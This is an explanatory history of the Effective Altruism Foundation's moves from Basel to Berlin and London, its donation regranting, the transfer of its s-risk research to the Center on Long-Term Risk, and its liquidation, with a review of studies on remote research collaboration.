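# The Effective Altruism Foundation's moves from Basel to Berlin and London

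## What was the Effective Altruism Foundation, and how did a Basel charity come to be run from Berlin?

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was a Swiss charity that grew out of two associations in Basel. Its staff raised money for other charities, campaigned for animals, spread the ideas of effective altruism in the German-speaking countries and did research on how to prevent extreme suffering in the far future. The foundation kept its legal seat in Basel but moved its headquarters twice in four years:

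- November 2015: the Basel association GBS Switzerland transferred its activities and funds to EAF.
- 2016: EAF opened a headquarters in Berlin.
- 2018: the Berlin staff moved into the offices of the Benckiser Stiftung Zukunft, a large German foundation.
- 2019: EAF moved its headquarters to Primrose Hill in London.

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and then act on it. The Giordano Bruno Stiftung, a German humanist foundation that helped start the Basel work, takes the central argument of its introduction, *Effective Altruism*, from the philosopher Peter Singer. Someone walking past a pond sees a child drowning and can safely wade in, but doing so would ruin a 500-euro suit. Hardly anyone would let the child die to keep the suit. According to the argument, it is therefore inconsistent to spend 500 euros on a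 luxury when the same money could prevent suffering and death elsewhere. A further, empirical claim is that some aid organisations achieve several orders of magnitude more per euro than others, so the choice of charity can matter more than the size of the gift.

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) aimed to help an unusually wide range of beings. Its purpose, according to the charter on its transparency page, was to improve the lives of "as many sentient beings as extensively as possible". Sentient beings are those that can feel pleasure and pain, including farm animals and wild animals as well as people. EAF's researchers gave particular weight to preventing suffering, as opposed to creating happiness.

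That led to the idea that later became the main focus of the foundation's work, the s-risk. An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The foundation's *Annual Review 2017* describes s-risks as a class of dystopian futures and argues that preventing them should have ethical priority, especially where new technologies are involved. In its plans for 2020, the foundation named three routes to such a future: malevolence, accident and conflict, for example when powerful AI systems make strategic threats. When a reader asked whether the astronomical scale mostly depended on artificial sentience, meaning computer programs that can suffer, the foundation answered that it did, though whether such programs are possible was one of its open research questions. Concern about s-risks overlaps with longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a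 leading moral priority, but many longtermists worry more about human extinction than about s-risks.

### Two associations in Basel

Two Basel membership associations, each a *Verein* under Swiss law, preceded EAF. GBS Switzerland was a local chapter of the Giordano Bruno Stiftung. The other, Effective Altruism Switzerland (EACH), mattered largely because it obtained tax-deductible status a little before GBS Switzerland did. Some large early donors therefore gave to EACH, and some employees had their contracts there. Both associations paid for the same projects, and in practice they seem to have operated as one organization with separate accounts.

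The foundation replaced both GBS Switzerland and EACH. GBS Switzerland handed over all its activities and funds in November 2015 and then went dormant, and EACH dissolved on 15 December. The accounts on the Effective Altruism Foundation's transparency page show that it received CHF 289,006 from GBS Switzerland that year and CHF 6,502 from EACH. In December 2015 the Giordano Bruno Stiftung told its readers that effective altruism had begun as a joint project with its Swiss chapter, and that a separate foundation had emerged from that chapter.

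The two associations and the new foundation together spent about CHF 1.12 million in 2015, and 65 percent of it went to other charities as grants. Much of this was regranting, in which a donor gives to a charity at home, deducts the gift from tax, and names another charity, often abroad, to receive the money. The remaining CHF 391,000 or so paid for four of the group's own projects.

Sentience Politics campaigned politically for animals, mainly through Swiss ballot initiatives, in which citizens collect signatures to force a public vote. Its causes included vegan menus in public canteens and basic rights for primates. Raising for Effective Giving (REG), launched at the 2014 World Series of Poker in Las Vegas, persuaded professional poker players to give part of their winnings to charities it judged cost-effective. Outreach covered talks, student groups, media work and advice on donations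 and careers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The Foundational Research Institute (FRI), founded in 2013, was the research division and studied how to reduce suffering in the long run.

The Effective Altruism Foundation dates the launch of Sentience Politics to 2013 on its projects page but to 2014 in *Annual Review 2017*. The earlier year is more likely, because the accounts show that about a quarter of all spending in 2013 went to a project of that name.

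FRI was the smallest of the four in 2015, with CHF 72,261 compared with CHF 131,413 for outreach. The order changed in 2016, when the board allocated FRI half of the CHF 877,918 that donors gave without conditions. Only 14 percent of the CHF 372,375 given with conditions was for FRI, while REG and Sentience Politics each received more than twice as much. The board said it had weighed donors' preferences as well as its own judgment of where money would do the most good, so the gap doesn't precisely measure what the leadership wanted. But it suggests that the leadership was keener on research than many of its supporters were in the year the headquarters opened in Berlin.

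### The choice of Berlin

The Berlin plan was public before the foundation had taken over the association's work. On 12 October 2015 the *EA Newsletter* (2015), which volunteers sent to 5,656 subscribers, reported that the association, GBS Switzerland, was rebranding as the Effective Altruism Foundation and was "currently setting up a new EA hub in Berlin". In the same issue, Sentience Politics advertised for a project manager to establish it in Germany. The new name, the Berlin hub and the German expansion appeared together, so they were probably part of one plan.

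At the end of 2016, the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Our plans for 2017* listed the opening of the new headquarters, meaning the place where people worked, among the year's successes. In *ANBI Information*, a notice for Dutch donors, the foundation said it was located in both Basel and Berlin and gave a postal address in Basel. A year after the opening, in its plans for 2018, the foundation called itself "Berlin-based" and wrote that its employees worked from the Berlin office or remotely.

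In the yearly plans and reviews that it published in English from the end of 2016 to the end of 2019, the foundation gave no reason for choosing Berlin. The nearest thing to a stated purpose is the word "hub" in the newsletter, which someone else published, so any fuller explanation is inference.

The most likely reason is the size of the audience. EAF wanted to build a movement among German speakers, and Germany has about ten times as many inhabitants as Switzerland. Berlin also had the beginnings of a local scene. *Effective Altruism Berlin Meetup #3* (2015) announced a gathering on 24 May and mentioned a talk on effective altruism by the "Swiss GBS" three days earlier at Humboldt University. So the Basel group was already speaking to Berlin audiences some months before it announced the hub. The advertisement for a project manager in Germany also fits this explanation.

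Cost is a less well-supported explanation for the move. In *Secret Rationality Base in Europe*, an online discussion about where in Europe to found a community of rationalists, one commenter noted that EAF had moved its main office to Berlin and that Berlin was cheap. The commenter was an outsider arguing for the city, and did not say that EAF had moved there because it was cheap. EAF later compared living costs in Berlin and London, but that comparison doesn't explain why it left Basel. Swiss salaries and rents are high enough that money may well have played a part, but nothing from the foundation confirms it.

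Berlin was, however, a poor base for ballot initiatives, the group's most distinctive political tool, which worked best in Switzerland and continued to work there. In 2016, after the Berlin office had opened, EAF and Sentience Politics filed initiatives in Basel, Lucerne and Zurich. Their only Berlin petition, in the district of Friedrichshain-Kreuzberg, started several months late because nobody in Sentience Politics had clear responsibility for it.

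### Growth, a resignation and a retreat

In May 2016, during its first year in Berlin, the foundation held a two-day Sentience Conference in the city on strategies for reducing suffering, with 25 speakers and more than 300 participants. That October, it hosted the first meetup for local effective altruism groups in Berlin, as well as EAGxBerlin, a regional effective altruism conference that drew more than 250 people. EAF had held the 2015 edition of the conference in Basel. When EAGxBerlin returned in 2017, attendance rose to 350.

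Staff doubled over the same twelve months, from about 13 full-time equivalents (two half-time employees count as one) to 25 or slightly more. The growth soon strained the foundation, which admitted in *Our plans for 2017* that it had spread its resources over too many projects, answered important requests late, dropped a planned conference in Geneva partly for lack of staff, and expanded Sentience Politics abroad without explaining to its supporters why.

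Adriano Mannino, who had co-founded EAF and was president of its board, left around then. His colleagues called him the main creative mind behind many of its activities. When the foundation announced his resignation as president and board member, it cited strategic differences between him and the management, his wish to concentrate on research and writing, and possible conflicts of interest with new projects he meant to co-found. It did not mention Berlin. The announcement is undated, but the foundation mentioned a "recent leadership change" in its plans for 2017, and a year later it dated a change in executive management to the end of 2016. It did not name Mannino in either text. It is reasonable to read his departure as part of the same upheaval, though board president and executive manager are different posts, and the foundation distinguished him from "our management" in the announcement.

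The new managers then reviewed the strategy and concluded in *Annual Review 2017* that EAF had "grown too fast without adequate long-term planning in some areas". By the end of 2017 the staff had fallen from 25 full-time equivalents to 18.5. Half of that drop, a little over three positions, came from the separation of Sentience Politics. The foundation did not break down the other half. It planned 14 to 19 positions for 2018.

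Sentience Politics had been the clearest case of overreach. It began to expand internationally in the second half of 2016, but EAF called off the expansion early in 2017. In June, EAF announced that the project would continue as two independent organisations. One kept the name and the Swiss campaigns, including a planned national initiative against factory farming. The other, the Sentience Institute, took over the international research on effective animal advocacy, with a starting grant of 60,000 dollars from EAF. Research on the suffering of wild animals stayed in the foundation as a largely self-governing side project. EAF was pleased with the result but admitted that the talks, which followed long periods of uncertainty, had been needlessly strenuous for everyone involved.

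The move to Berlin clearly led to the conferences and meetups in the city. It did not cause the contraction, at least not directly, because the headquarters stayed in Berlin throughout and the foundation attributed the cuts to the strategy review that followed the change of management. The foundation also credited the new management with a looser style, in which projects answered less to the centre and made decisions faster. It announced that it would no longer see itself as a think tank but as a "project incubator". This change was smaller than it sounds, since the foundation had already called itself both on the registration page for *Effective Altruism Global X Berlin 2016* (2016).

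The reason staff doubled in 2016 is less clear. The increase coincided with the opening of the office and came before the new management's review, and some of the hiring must have served the German expansion, which was based in Berlin. But FRI's budget was also growing, and its research did not depend on a German audience. The foundation never said how many of the new posts were in Berlin. Its harsh verdict on the growth came from the new managers, who had some reason to contrast their own period sharply with the one before. They reported that the smaller team achieved results "of a similar magnitude", but offered no measure that would let an outsider check this across all the projects. One large item, the donations raised for other charities, depended heavily on a few rich donors.

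### The Benckiser offices

At the end of 2017, EAF had three main projects left: community building and fundraising, with three to four planned positions each, and FRI, with five to nine. As part of its fundraising, EAF wanted to advise more wealthy donors in Germany and Switzerland, and it named the Benckiser Stiftung Zukunft as one organisation it might work with more closely. During 2018 it moved into that foundation's offices in Berlin, according to its plans for 2019. The space was probably free. When EAF explained its higher costs per employee after the move to London, it wrote that it no longer had access to free office space. It did not say who had provided that space, but the Benckiser offices are the last ones it is known to have used in Berlin.

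By then the most likely reason for being in Berlin had weakened, because EAF was handing its German-language community building to others and concentrating on s-risks from advanced AI. After EAF published its plans for 2019, a reader asked what set its research apart from that of similar organisations, and guessed that it was a combination of location and philosophical focus. The reply was that it was "just the philosophical focus, not the geographic location".

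## Why did it leave Berlin for London in 2019?

EAF said it left Berlin for London to attract and retain staff better, and to collaborate with other researchers and effective altruism organisations in London and Oxford. Both reasons are in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020*, which EAF first issued under its own name at the end of 2019. EAF's research project, FRI, took the name Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in March 2020. EAF moved its headquarters, and its team of six was to work from offices in Primrose Hill, north London. Some researchers still worked remotely, and EAF expected a few of them to join the office during 2020.

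The decision became public in the summer of 2019, when *EA Organization Updates* (2019), a round-up of the movement's news for July, reported that EAF had decided to relocate from Berlin "to the UK". The round-up probably appeared before 11 August, because the same entry invited grant applications until that date. EAF's plans for 2020, which include a fund balance for mid-December, describe the move in the past tense, so the headquarters moved between the summer and December 2019. The plans don't give the month.

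EAF mentioned only collaboration in July and added the point about staff later. That may mean little, since the July notice was a single sentence. EAF didn't mention wanting to be near AI companies either time, although DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

The argument about staff is hard to check, since EAF didn't publish how many employees left because of Berlin or how many candidates refused to live there. It reported making two job offers in 2019, for a research analyst and an operations analyst. One candidate declined, and the other appointment failed within a few months. But EAF blamed its own hiring, which it thought had been too fast and too vague about the roles, and didn't mention the location.

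### From a German-speaking public to a research community

When it announced its new name, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) listed the move to London among several changes that followed from a "change of strategy". EAF had depended on a German-speaking public for its ballot initiatives and community building.

By the end of 2019 EAF had given up much of that work or was trying to. It had handed community building to local groups and to the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford organisation that coordinates the movement. Its project on wild animal suffering had merged with another group in January 2019 and become independent. EAF had also dropped its plan to advise wealthy donors and was looking for someone to take over its regranting. It planned to keep raising money from poker players, but not to expand that work.

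For the s-risk research that remained, EAF needed a different kind of person. The research agenda for 2020 drew on computer science, economics, political science and philosophy. Its questions included how advanced AI systems might make commitments that others can believe, and how they might bargain without a failed negotiation ending in destructive conflict. EAF wanted people who could work across these disciplines and at least partly shared its priorities. It thought the longtermist community was the place to find them, so it set out to make s-risks a well-established priority there.

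Few of those people were in Berlin, judging by the three research workshops EAF held in 2019. The Berlin workshop, in March, was for junior researchers. In May, EAF brought together 21 AI safety and strategy researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, including some from DeepMind, OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The November workshop, near London, mixed junior and more experienced people. For 2020, EAF planned more workshops near London and in the Bay Area and mentioned none in Berlin. This pattern fits the reason EAF gave for moving, though three workshops are a small sample and EAF chose whom to invite.

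Oxford had the densest cluster of such groups in Europe. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of many of the movement's organisations, recommended $776,271 for an Oxford office to be shared by four of them: the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Global Priorities Institute and the Forethought Foundation. *Effective Altruism London Landscape*, a local guide written after the pandemic began, says that more organisations had also started in London or moved there in the preceding few years. It adds that they rarely held public events and so had limited contact with the wider community. This matters less to a research group looking for colleagues than to newcomers who want to attend events.

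These reasons don't explain why EAF preferred London to the Bay Area, where it had held its most senior workshop. The published plans don't compare the two. One guess is that moving to London was much less disruptive for a team already living in Berlin.

### Closer to the people who worry about extinction

Longtermists who worried mainly about human extinction and those who worried about s-risks shared many concerns, especially about AI, but they could also alarm each other. Someone who prioritizes preventing suffering may doubt that humanity's survival is good if the future could contain suffering on an astronomical scale. People trying to prevent extinction can hear that doubt as indifference or worse.

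EAF wrote that the two camps had hardly collaborated until 2018, and that its research had received less attention as a result. It had spent four years trying to bring them closer together. It asked people in other groups for feedback, visited them and, partly in response to their feedback, did less public moral advocacy and more research. In 2019 it worked with Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at Open Philanthropy, on two sets of guidelines for writing about the long-term future. In his guidelines, Beckstead encouraged longtermist authors to give more space to the beliefs and priorities of people concerned with s-risks. In its own, EAF asked authors on its side to write about pessimistic views of the future with more nuance, to consider stressing moral uncertainty and cooperation, and to anticipate misunderstandings.

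Some supporters disliked the bargain. One reader of the plans for 2020 argued that it was lopsided because mainstream longtermists would only have to mention bad futures that they already had reason to care about, while authors with suffering-focused views would have to present the best arguments against their own position. EAF replied that the two documents made fairly similar requests and that balanced writing would persuade more people, but conceded that it should have sought feedback on the guidelines more systematically.

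In 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million over two years. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the grant was for research, general operations and grantmaking. Open Philanthropy described it in a newsletter as support for "some aspects of its research and general operations". EAF connected the grant with the guidelines, which it expected to make major funders more interested in s-risks. Neither organization connected it with the move to London. The grant and the move are in separate entries of the July 2019 round-up, and neither entry suggests that Open Philanthropy asked for the move.

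The money did make an expensive city easier to afford. Spread evenly, it came to about half of the $994,000 that EAF budgeted for 2020, though part of it was for grants to others. Open Philanthropy kept giving after the move, and by July 2022 its grants to the foundation had reached nearly $2.3 million, according to *Effective Altruism Foundation*, an entry in the EA Forum's online encyclopedia.

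### The review of disruptive research teams

Another of EAF's arguments for bringing people together concerned its own researchers. While the headquarters was still in Berlin, Stefan Torges, an EAF employee, reviewed what makes some research teams "disruptive", meaning that they have an outsized influence on their field or on society. He found little academic work on such teams, so he relied on two broader studies of productive and innovative groups, a 1992 literature review by Bland and Ruffin, covering roughly 80 studies, and a 2009 meta-analysis by Hülseger, Anderson and Salgado, covering 104. He added seven case studies: the RAND Corporation, the Santa Fe Institute, Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, Bell Labs, Lockheed's Skunk Works, the Los Alamos Laboratory, and the partnership of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

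Torges concluded that a shared physical space seemed important. Several of the seven groups had put their researchers in one place, and some had designed their offices so that people would run into each other. Bland and Ruffin also thought proximity probably helped. The meta-analysis gave only indirect support, because it measured communication, not distance. Innovation correlated with good communication inside the team (0.36) and more strongly with communication outside it (0.48, from only seven studies).

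He acknowledged that this evidence was weak. He had picked the seven cases by asking around and reading, and had no comparison group of teams that shared an office and achieved nothing. All the evidence that proximity helps came from a time when electronic communication was far less advanced. He still thought that chance meetings were extremely hard to recreate online.

Torges concluded that remote work had greater drawbacks than he had assumed, and that EAF should try to create an office suited to its researchers, who might then be willing to relocate. In its plans for 2020, the foundation drew two lessons from the review. It lacked research leadership, which it soon addressed by making Jesse Clifton research director, and its research staff needed to be physically closer together.

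The second lesson supports having a shared office, but that office could have been in Berlin. It favours London only if researchers would move there more readily than to Berlin, or would gain more from their neighbours there. Torges's finding on outside communication slightly supports the idea that they would gain more. But he thought the most valuable outside communication was short, intense exchange in person with people working on similar problems, and EAF was already getting that from workshops in three different places.

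### Does distance hurt research?

Larger studies have appeared since the move. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, analysed 20 million research papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents. They gave each paper a disruption score of (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*), where *a* is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the references. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means that the paper displaced the work it was built on. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96.

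The share of papers with a score above zero fell from 28 percent when all the authors worked in one city to 22 percent when they were more than 600 kilometres apart. Scientific American's *Collaborating in Person May Spark More Innovative Research* reported this raw difference as a drop of roughly a quarter. But remote teams also differ from local ones in size, field, period and experience. After Lin and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the drop was less than one percentage point, from 20.4 to 19.5 percent.

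They also used the contribution statements of nearly 90,000 papers to compare the same scientists working on site and remotely. The scientists helped conceive the research in 63 percent of cases on site and 51 percent remotely. In remote teams, the most and least cited authors seldom developed ideas together, while on site the gap in citations hardly mattered. This is probably the best argument for giving a small group with junior researchers and no experienced lead, like EAF's in 2019, a shared office.

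In *Disrupting Science*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) found a more complicated result with similar data, although Carl Benedikt Frey worked on both studies. They followed teams that published in several years and compared their papers before and after a member moved to another institution. Over the whole period from 1961 to 2020, a team that split up became 0.6 percentage points less likely to publish highly disruptive work, from a base of about 10 percent. The effect was clearly negative in every period up to 2010, statistically indistinguishable from zero after that, and turned positive after 2015.

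Chen and colleagues credit better tools, such as video calls and shared online documents. Their direct evidence is fairly thin. The penalty was smaller where authors' countries had more broadband subscriptions, but this result only just passes the loosest conventional test of significance. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, report a penalty in all periods. Part of the conflict may be explained by how the teams count sites, since Lin and colleagues treat two universities in the same city as one site and Chen and colleagues treat them as two. The most recent papers have also had the least time to collect citations, so the years in which the reversal appears are the hardest to measure.

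Evidence from the pandemic is inconclusive. In *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025) examined 1.6 million preprints and found that after 2020 researchers collaborated over longer distances, while their papers received fewer citations in the first year. They suspect that the loss of spontaneous meetings lowered the quality of research. But much else changed in those years, so the two trends may be unrelated. Citations also don't measure disruption. Lin and colleagues found that papers by more distant teams were cited more but were less disruptive.

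If the penalty had faded by 2019, as Chen and colleagues' figures suggest, then EAF's second lesson was weaker than it looked. They also found that, after 2010, split teams did better when the move took a member to a higher-ranked university, presumably because that person passed on what they learned there. Similarly, EAF might have gained much from Oxford and London by posting one or two people there and leaving the rest in Berlin. The analogy is loose, since these studies cover co-authors, mostly at universities, and EAF was a charity with a handful of staff. They also don't show whether a good researcher would have taken a job in Berlin at all, and in such a small team, one good hire could easily outweigh an effect of this size.

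### Objections, and the Pivotal comparison

Some people in EAF's network opposed the decision and had the impression that the foundation had not thought about it carefully. EAF stood by the move, but listed among its mistakes of 2019 that it had not communicated the decision very carefully in some instances. It did not name the critics or repeat their arguments.

EAF added that it had then "invested some time to provide more background on our reasoning". Neither the plans for 2020 nor the announcement of the new name includes that background, and the announcement gives the case for London in one sentence. EAF may have given the background privately to the people who complained. The public record therefore has no estimate of the move's cost and no account of the alternatives EAF considered.

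The disagreement may have resembled one about a later, better-documented move. In 2024 the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative renamed itself Pivotal Research and moved its summer fellowship, a nine-week programme for new researchers on global catastrophic risks, from Switzerland to London. A reader commented under the announcement by Pivotal Research (2024) that London offered more contacts and easier access to mentors, but that it already had similar programmes. Mainland Europe had been more neglected, the reader added, so a fellowship there might add more.

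Pivotal largely agreed with these points. It left mainly because the Swiss network was small, and it wanted its fellows surrounded by people in the same field. Being near mentors mattered less, since most would meet the fellows online anyway. Pivotal had also learned that a fellowship alone is a poor way to build a new hub, because it lasts one season and few participants stay. It saw value in projects outside the established centres and was considering more of them. It had moved only the fellowship, not the whole organisation.

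EAF had the same reason to leave as Pivotal, but a stronger reason to stay. It worked all year round and had coordinated the effective altruism community in the German-speaking countries until 2018, so it was better placed than a summer programme to keep a hub alive. In August 2019, around the time the decision became public, EAF realised that it had not done enough to hand over national coordination of the German community and had to put more resources into the handover. But by then it no longer wanted to build a hub for German speakers, so the argument from neglect lost most of its force. Pivotal Research again held its summer fellowship in person in London in 2026, with about 25 fellows.

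## Which legal entities stayed in Switzerland and Germany, and how did they end?

When EAF's staff moved to London, a foundation in Basel and a registered association in Berlin remained. Both were named Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus, German for Effective Altruism Foundation. They collected tax-deductible donations, and until the end of 2021 the Basel foundation also ran the research project that became CLR. The foundation went into liquidation on 16 December 2024, and the association has been inactive since 2025.

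### The foundation in Basel

The Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus was a foundation (*Stiftung*) under Articles 80 ff. of the Swiss Civil Code. A Swiss foundation has no members or owners. Its founder dedicates assets to a fixed purpose, and a state authority checks that the board uses them for it. The Stiftung was registered in the commercial register of the canton of Basel-Stadt, and the federal foundation authority in Bern supervised it. Its charter probably dates from the summer of 2015, because the link to it in the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Investment Policy* (2019) contains the date 24 July 2015.

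When the board approved that policy in December 2019, the foundation described itself as located in Basel and London, rather than Basel and Berlin as it had earlier. Its Basel address changed from Efringerstrasse to Hochbergerstrasse, but its legal seat stayed in Basel.

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) didn't explain why it kept its seat in Basel, but it had little reason to move it. Its charter was broad enough that it could switch from ballot initiatives to AI research without a new one. The charter's general aim was to improve the lives of sentient beings, and it also committed EAF to reducing poverty and animal suffering, improving international cooperation and promoting responsible approaches to future technologies. EAF was also exempt from tax in Basel, and its Swiss donors needed a tax-exempt charity to give to.

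The research project, FRI, had no legal form of its own. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, volunteers did all its work in 2013, and it spent $28,422 in 2014. FRI still had a separate financial statement for 2016, but from 2018 EAF included FRI's finances in a general category called "EAF core". EAF drew up the project's budget in Swiss francs as late as 2021, more than a year after the headquarters moved to London.

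### How a donation crossed the border

Regranting gave EAF a practical reason to keep legal entities in countries that its managers had left. Suppose that a donor in Zurich wanted to give 1,000 francs to a charity in the United States, where most of EAF's partner organisations worked. If she sent the money there directly, she would normally lose the tax deduction. Through EAF, the gift went like this:

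1. The donor registered with EAF, gave her address and named the charity she wanted to support.
2. She paid the 1,000 francs to the foundation in Basel. In law, this was a gift to a Swiss charity.
3. EAF recorded the payment, from 2017 with software that processed all incoming donations automatically.
4. EAF granted the money to the American charity.
5. Early the next year, EAF emailed the donor one receipt for all her gifts of the past year, and she deducted them from her taxable income.

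The service was free. According to its donation page, *Switzerland For Swiss taxpayers only*, EAF issued receipts to donors who had given at least 100 francs in the year and dated donations by the day the money arrived. A transfer made in late December could therefore count toward the next tax year.

EAF probably needed a German charity so that German donors could deduct their gifts. Germany's Federal Central Tax Office keeps a register of organisations that can receive deductible gifts. Foreign charities can apply to join it if they are in the European Union or the European Economic Area, and Switzerland is in neither. Direct gifts to charities outside those areas are generally not deductible, according to the law firm CMS's *Taxation of charity donations to EU public benefit organisations in Germany*. These are the current rules, and EAF would have needed a German charity for this reason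 only if the same limit applied then.

The Berlin association, the Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus, e.V., most likely filled that role. "E.V." stands for *eingetragener Verein*, a registered association with members, so despite the word *Stiftung* ("foundation") in its name, it was not a foundation in the Swiss sense. It had charitable status and an address in Rodenbergstraße. Its web page has no founding date. EAF opened the regranting service to Swiss donors in 2014 and to Germans later, and would have needed a German entity from then on.

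Dutch donors could give directly to the Basel foundation. The Effective Altruism Foundation gave a Dutch tax number in its notice for them and presented itself as an ANBI, the Dutch category for public benefit organisations.

### Many donations, little net gain

From 2014 to late 2021, EAF processed more than 28,000 donations from over 6,000 donors in 62 countries. The donations totalled more than €19 million, an average of about €680 each, and supported almost 50 organisations.

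The benefit was much smaller than that total because most donors would have given anyway. In 2018, EAF regranted $2,494,210 and estimated that about $400,000 of it, or 16 percent, was additional. After subtracting its expenses and the value of what its staff could have done instead, it estimated a net impact of $57,851. The same kind of estimate put the net impact of fundraising from poker players at $4.9 million that year.

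The net figure is so small that the service would have roughly broken even if the additional share had been 14 percent instead of 16. EAF also left out the hard-to-measure benefit that some people who came for a tax receipt may have become involved in effective altruism. If 2018 was a typical year, around €3 million of the €19 million was money that the charities would not otherwise have received. That was a substantial sum, but EAF had come to see regranting as a distraction from s-risk research.

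Effektiv Spenden ("donate effectively"), a platform that Sebastian Schwiecker launched in Germany in April 2019, took over EAF's donation regranting service. In *Effektiv Spenden takes over EAF’s donation regranting service* (2020), EAF wrote that the two teams had been in contact since 2018 and that it decided in mid-2019 to leave the service to a single organisation.

The handover took until the end of 2021. EAF stopped accepting gifts for other charities from German donors on 31 December 2020 and from Swiss donors a year later. It cancelled most monthly donations itself, but donors who paid by standing order had to cancel their own. EAF warned that it would allocate any later payments to CLR, so donors who missed the notice could have funded AI research instead of the charity they had chosen.

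Jonas Vollmer, a co-founder of EAF, was also an associate of Effektiv Spenden and continued to advise it on strategy. EAF named no successor for its Dutch donors.

### A British charity takes over the research

While EAF was winding down the Swiss service, its research project, the Center on Long-term Risk, was registered as a charity by the Charity Commission for England and Wales on 7 July 2021. The Commission's entry lists "Effective Altruism Foundation" as a previous name. EAF had already decided to stop using that name in public, partly because people confused it with the Centre for Effective Altruism, but had planned to keep it for its legal entities. An American affiliate was called Effective Altruism Foundation, Inc., so organisations in four countries have had the name in English or German.

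CLR's operations moved to the British charity at the end of 2021. According to CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2022), the foundation handed over furniture, computers and building improvements worth £48,611 on 31 December.

The new charity was legally independent, but many of the same people ran it. Four of the five people on EAF's board in December 2019 had become trustees of CLR by January 2022: Ruairí Donnelly, Max Daniel, Tobias Baumann and Linh Chi Nguyen. The fifth, David Althaus, stayed with the Swiss foundation and later became its president.

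CLR also received about 81 percent of its income up to the end of 2022 from related parties, meaning people or organisations with close ties to the charity or its trustees. The share fell to 54 percent in 2023 and 20 percent in 2024. CLR didn't name these donors in its accounts, so how much EAF gave is unknown. Much of the money may have come from Polaris Ventures, another Swiss non-profit affiliated with CLR.

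After the separation, EAF continued its old regranting arrangement on a smaller scale, with CLR as the recipient. In an earlier version of its *Transparency* page, CLR wrote that EAF still collected donations on its behalf, and EAF called this support its largest programme of 2022. The arrangement may have continued for tax reasons. Britain had left the European Union, so a German who gave directly to a London charity faced the same obstacle as one who gave to an American charity.

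EAF also paid grants that CLR's fund managers recommended, mostly to students and independent researchers. CLR gradually took over this task, as its first accounts and the Center on Long-term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023) show, along with the edition for 2024:

| Accounting period | Grants by EAF on CLR's advice | Grants by CLR's own fund |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to December 2022 | 9 ($304,350) | None |
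| 2023 | 4 (£63,900) | 3 (£31,533) |
| 2024 | 4 (£9,724) | 3 (£128,874) |

The first row probably covers only 2022, because CLR's public list of grants, *CLR Fund*, includes payments from summer and autumn 2021 that together exceed the total in the accounts. One was $251,060 that EAF paid to the University of Michigan in October 2021 for research on bargaining between intelligent agents. The list shows only one EAF grant in 2024, of £3,200. But both the list and the accounts show CLR taking over the payments.

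### The liquidation

CLR wrote in its report for 2024 that the Swiss foundation "opted to cease operations and began liquidation" that year. In a leaflet on closing legal entities, *Auflösung, Liquidation und Löschung juristischer Personen* (2024), the Basel commercial register office explains that a foundation needs an order from its supervisory authority to dissolve, whereas the members or shareholders of other organisations can pass a resolution to dissolve them. The board therefore presumably applied to the authority in Bern, which then issued the order.

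The foundation continued to exist after its dissolution on 16 December 2024. Under the rules in the leaflet, a dissolved organisation continues only to pay its debts, collect what it is owed and distribute what remains. The foundation added "in Liquidation" to its name, and Daniel Kestenholz, who had briefly been a trustee of the British charity in 2021, became the liquidator. The foundation passed both restricted and unrestricted donations to CLR, which did not publish the amount.

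Neither organisation gave a reason for the closure. The most likely one is that the foundation had almost nothing left to do. Effektiv Spenden had the regranting service, CLR had its own charity and bank accounts, and EAF's grants on CLR's advice had shrunk to less than £10,000 a year. By 2024 the foundation's main task was to collect money for another organisation, yet it still needed a board and, unless the authority exempted it, an auditor.

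In March 2026, the foundation's page still listed it with "in Liquidation" in its name and did not mention a deletion from the commercial register, which would end its legal existence. CLR wrote in the October 2026 version of its transparency page that EAF "ceased operations in 2025". This is broadly consistent with the liquidation having begun two weeks before the end of 2024, since most of the winding up must have come later.

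The Berlin association describes itself as "no longer active" as of 2025 but has not announced a dissolution. An inactive association can remain in the register for years. CLR's report for 2024, which a trustee signed in October 2025, lists the American affiliate and mentions no plan to close it.

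## What did the move to London change in its work?

The move made each employee much more expensive, and in London the organisation built up its own research team. Several other changes, including the end of its work for a German-speaking public, had already begun while the headquarters was in Berlin.

### What an employee cost

In December 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation planned to spend $925,000 in 2019 on 12 full-time-equivalent staff, or about $77,000 each. For 2020, its first full year in London, it planned to spend $994,000 on 7.4 full-time-equivalent staff, or about $134,000 each. Planned spending rose by 7 percent in total and by 74 percent per full-time equivalent.

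EAF put the increase down to the loss of its free office space and to London's higher cost of living, but didn't say how much each contributed.

Dividing the budget by the number of staff doesn't isolate the effect of the move. Both figures are plans, and EAF failed to fill two posts in 2019, so it may have employed fewer than 12 people and spent more on each. The mix of jobs also changed as EAF gave up community building and concentrated on research. Some costs, such as audits and workshops, depend little on the number of staff. If these came to $300,000 in both years, they would have added $25,000 per employee in 2019 and about $40,500 in 2020. That would explain about $15,500 of the $57,000 difference even if EAF had stayed in Berlin.

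The next budget suggests that the small team was not the main reason. In *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, the organisation, by then called the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), budgeted $1.83 million for 13.7 full-time equivalents in 2021. That is again about $134,000 each. If the same fixed costs had been spread over nearly twice as many people, that figure should have fallen.

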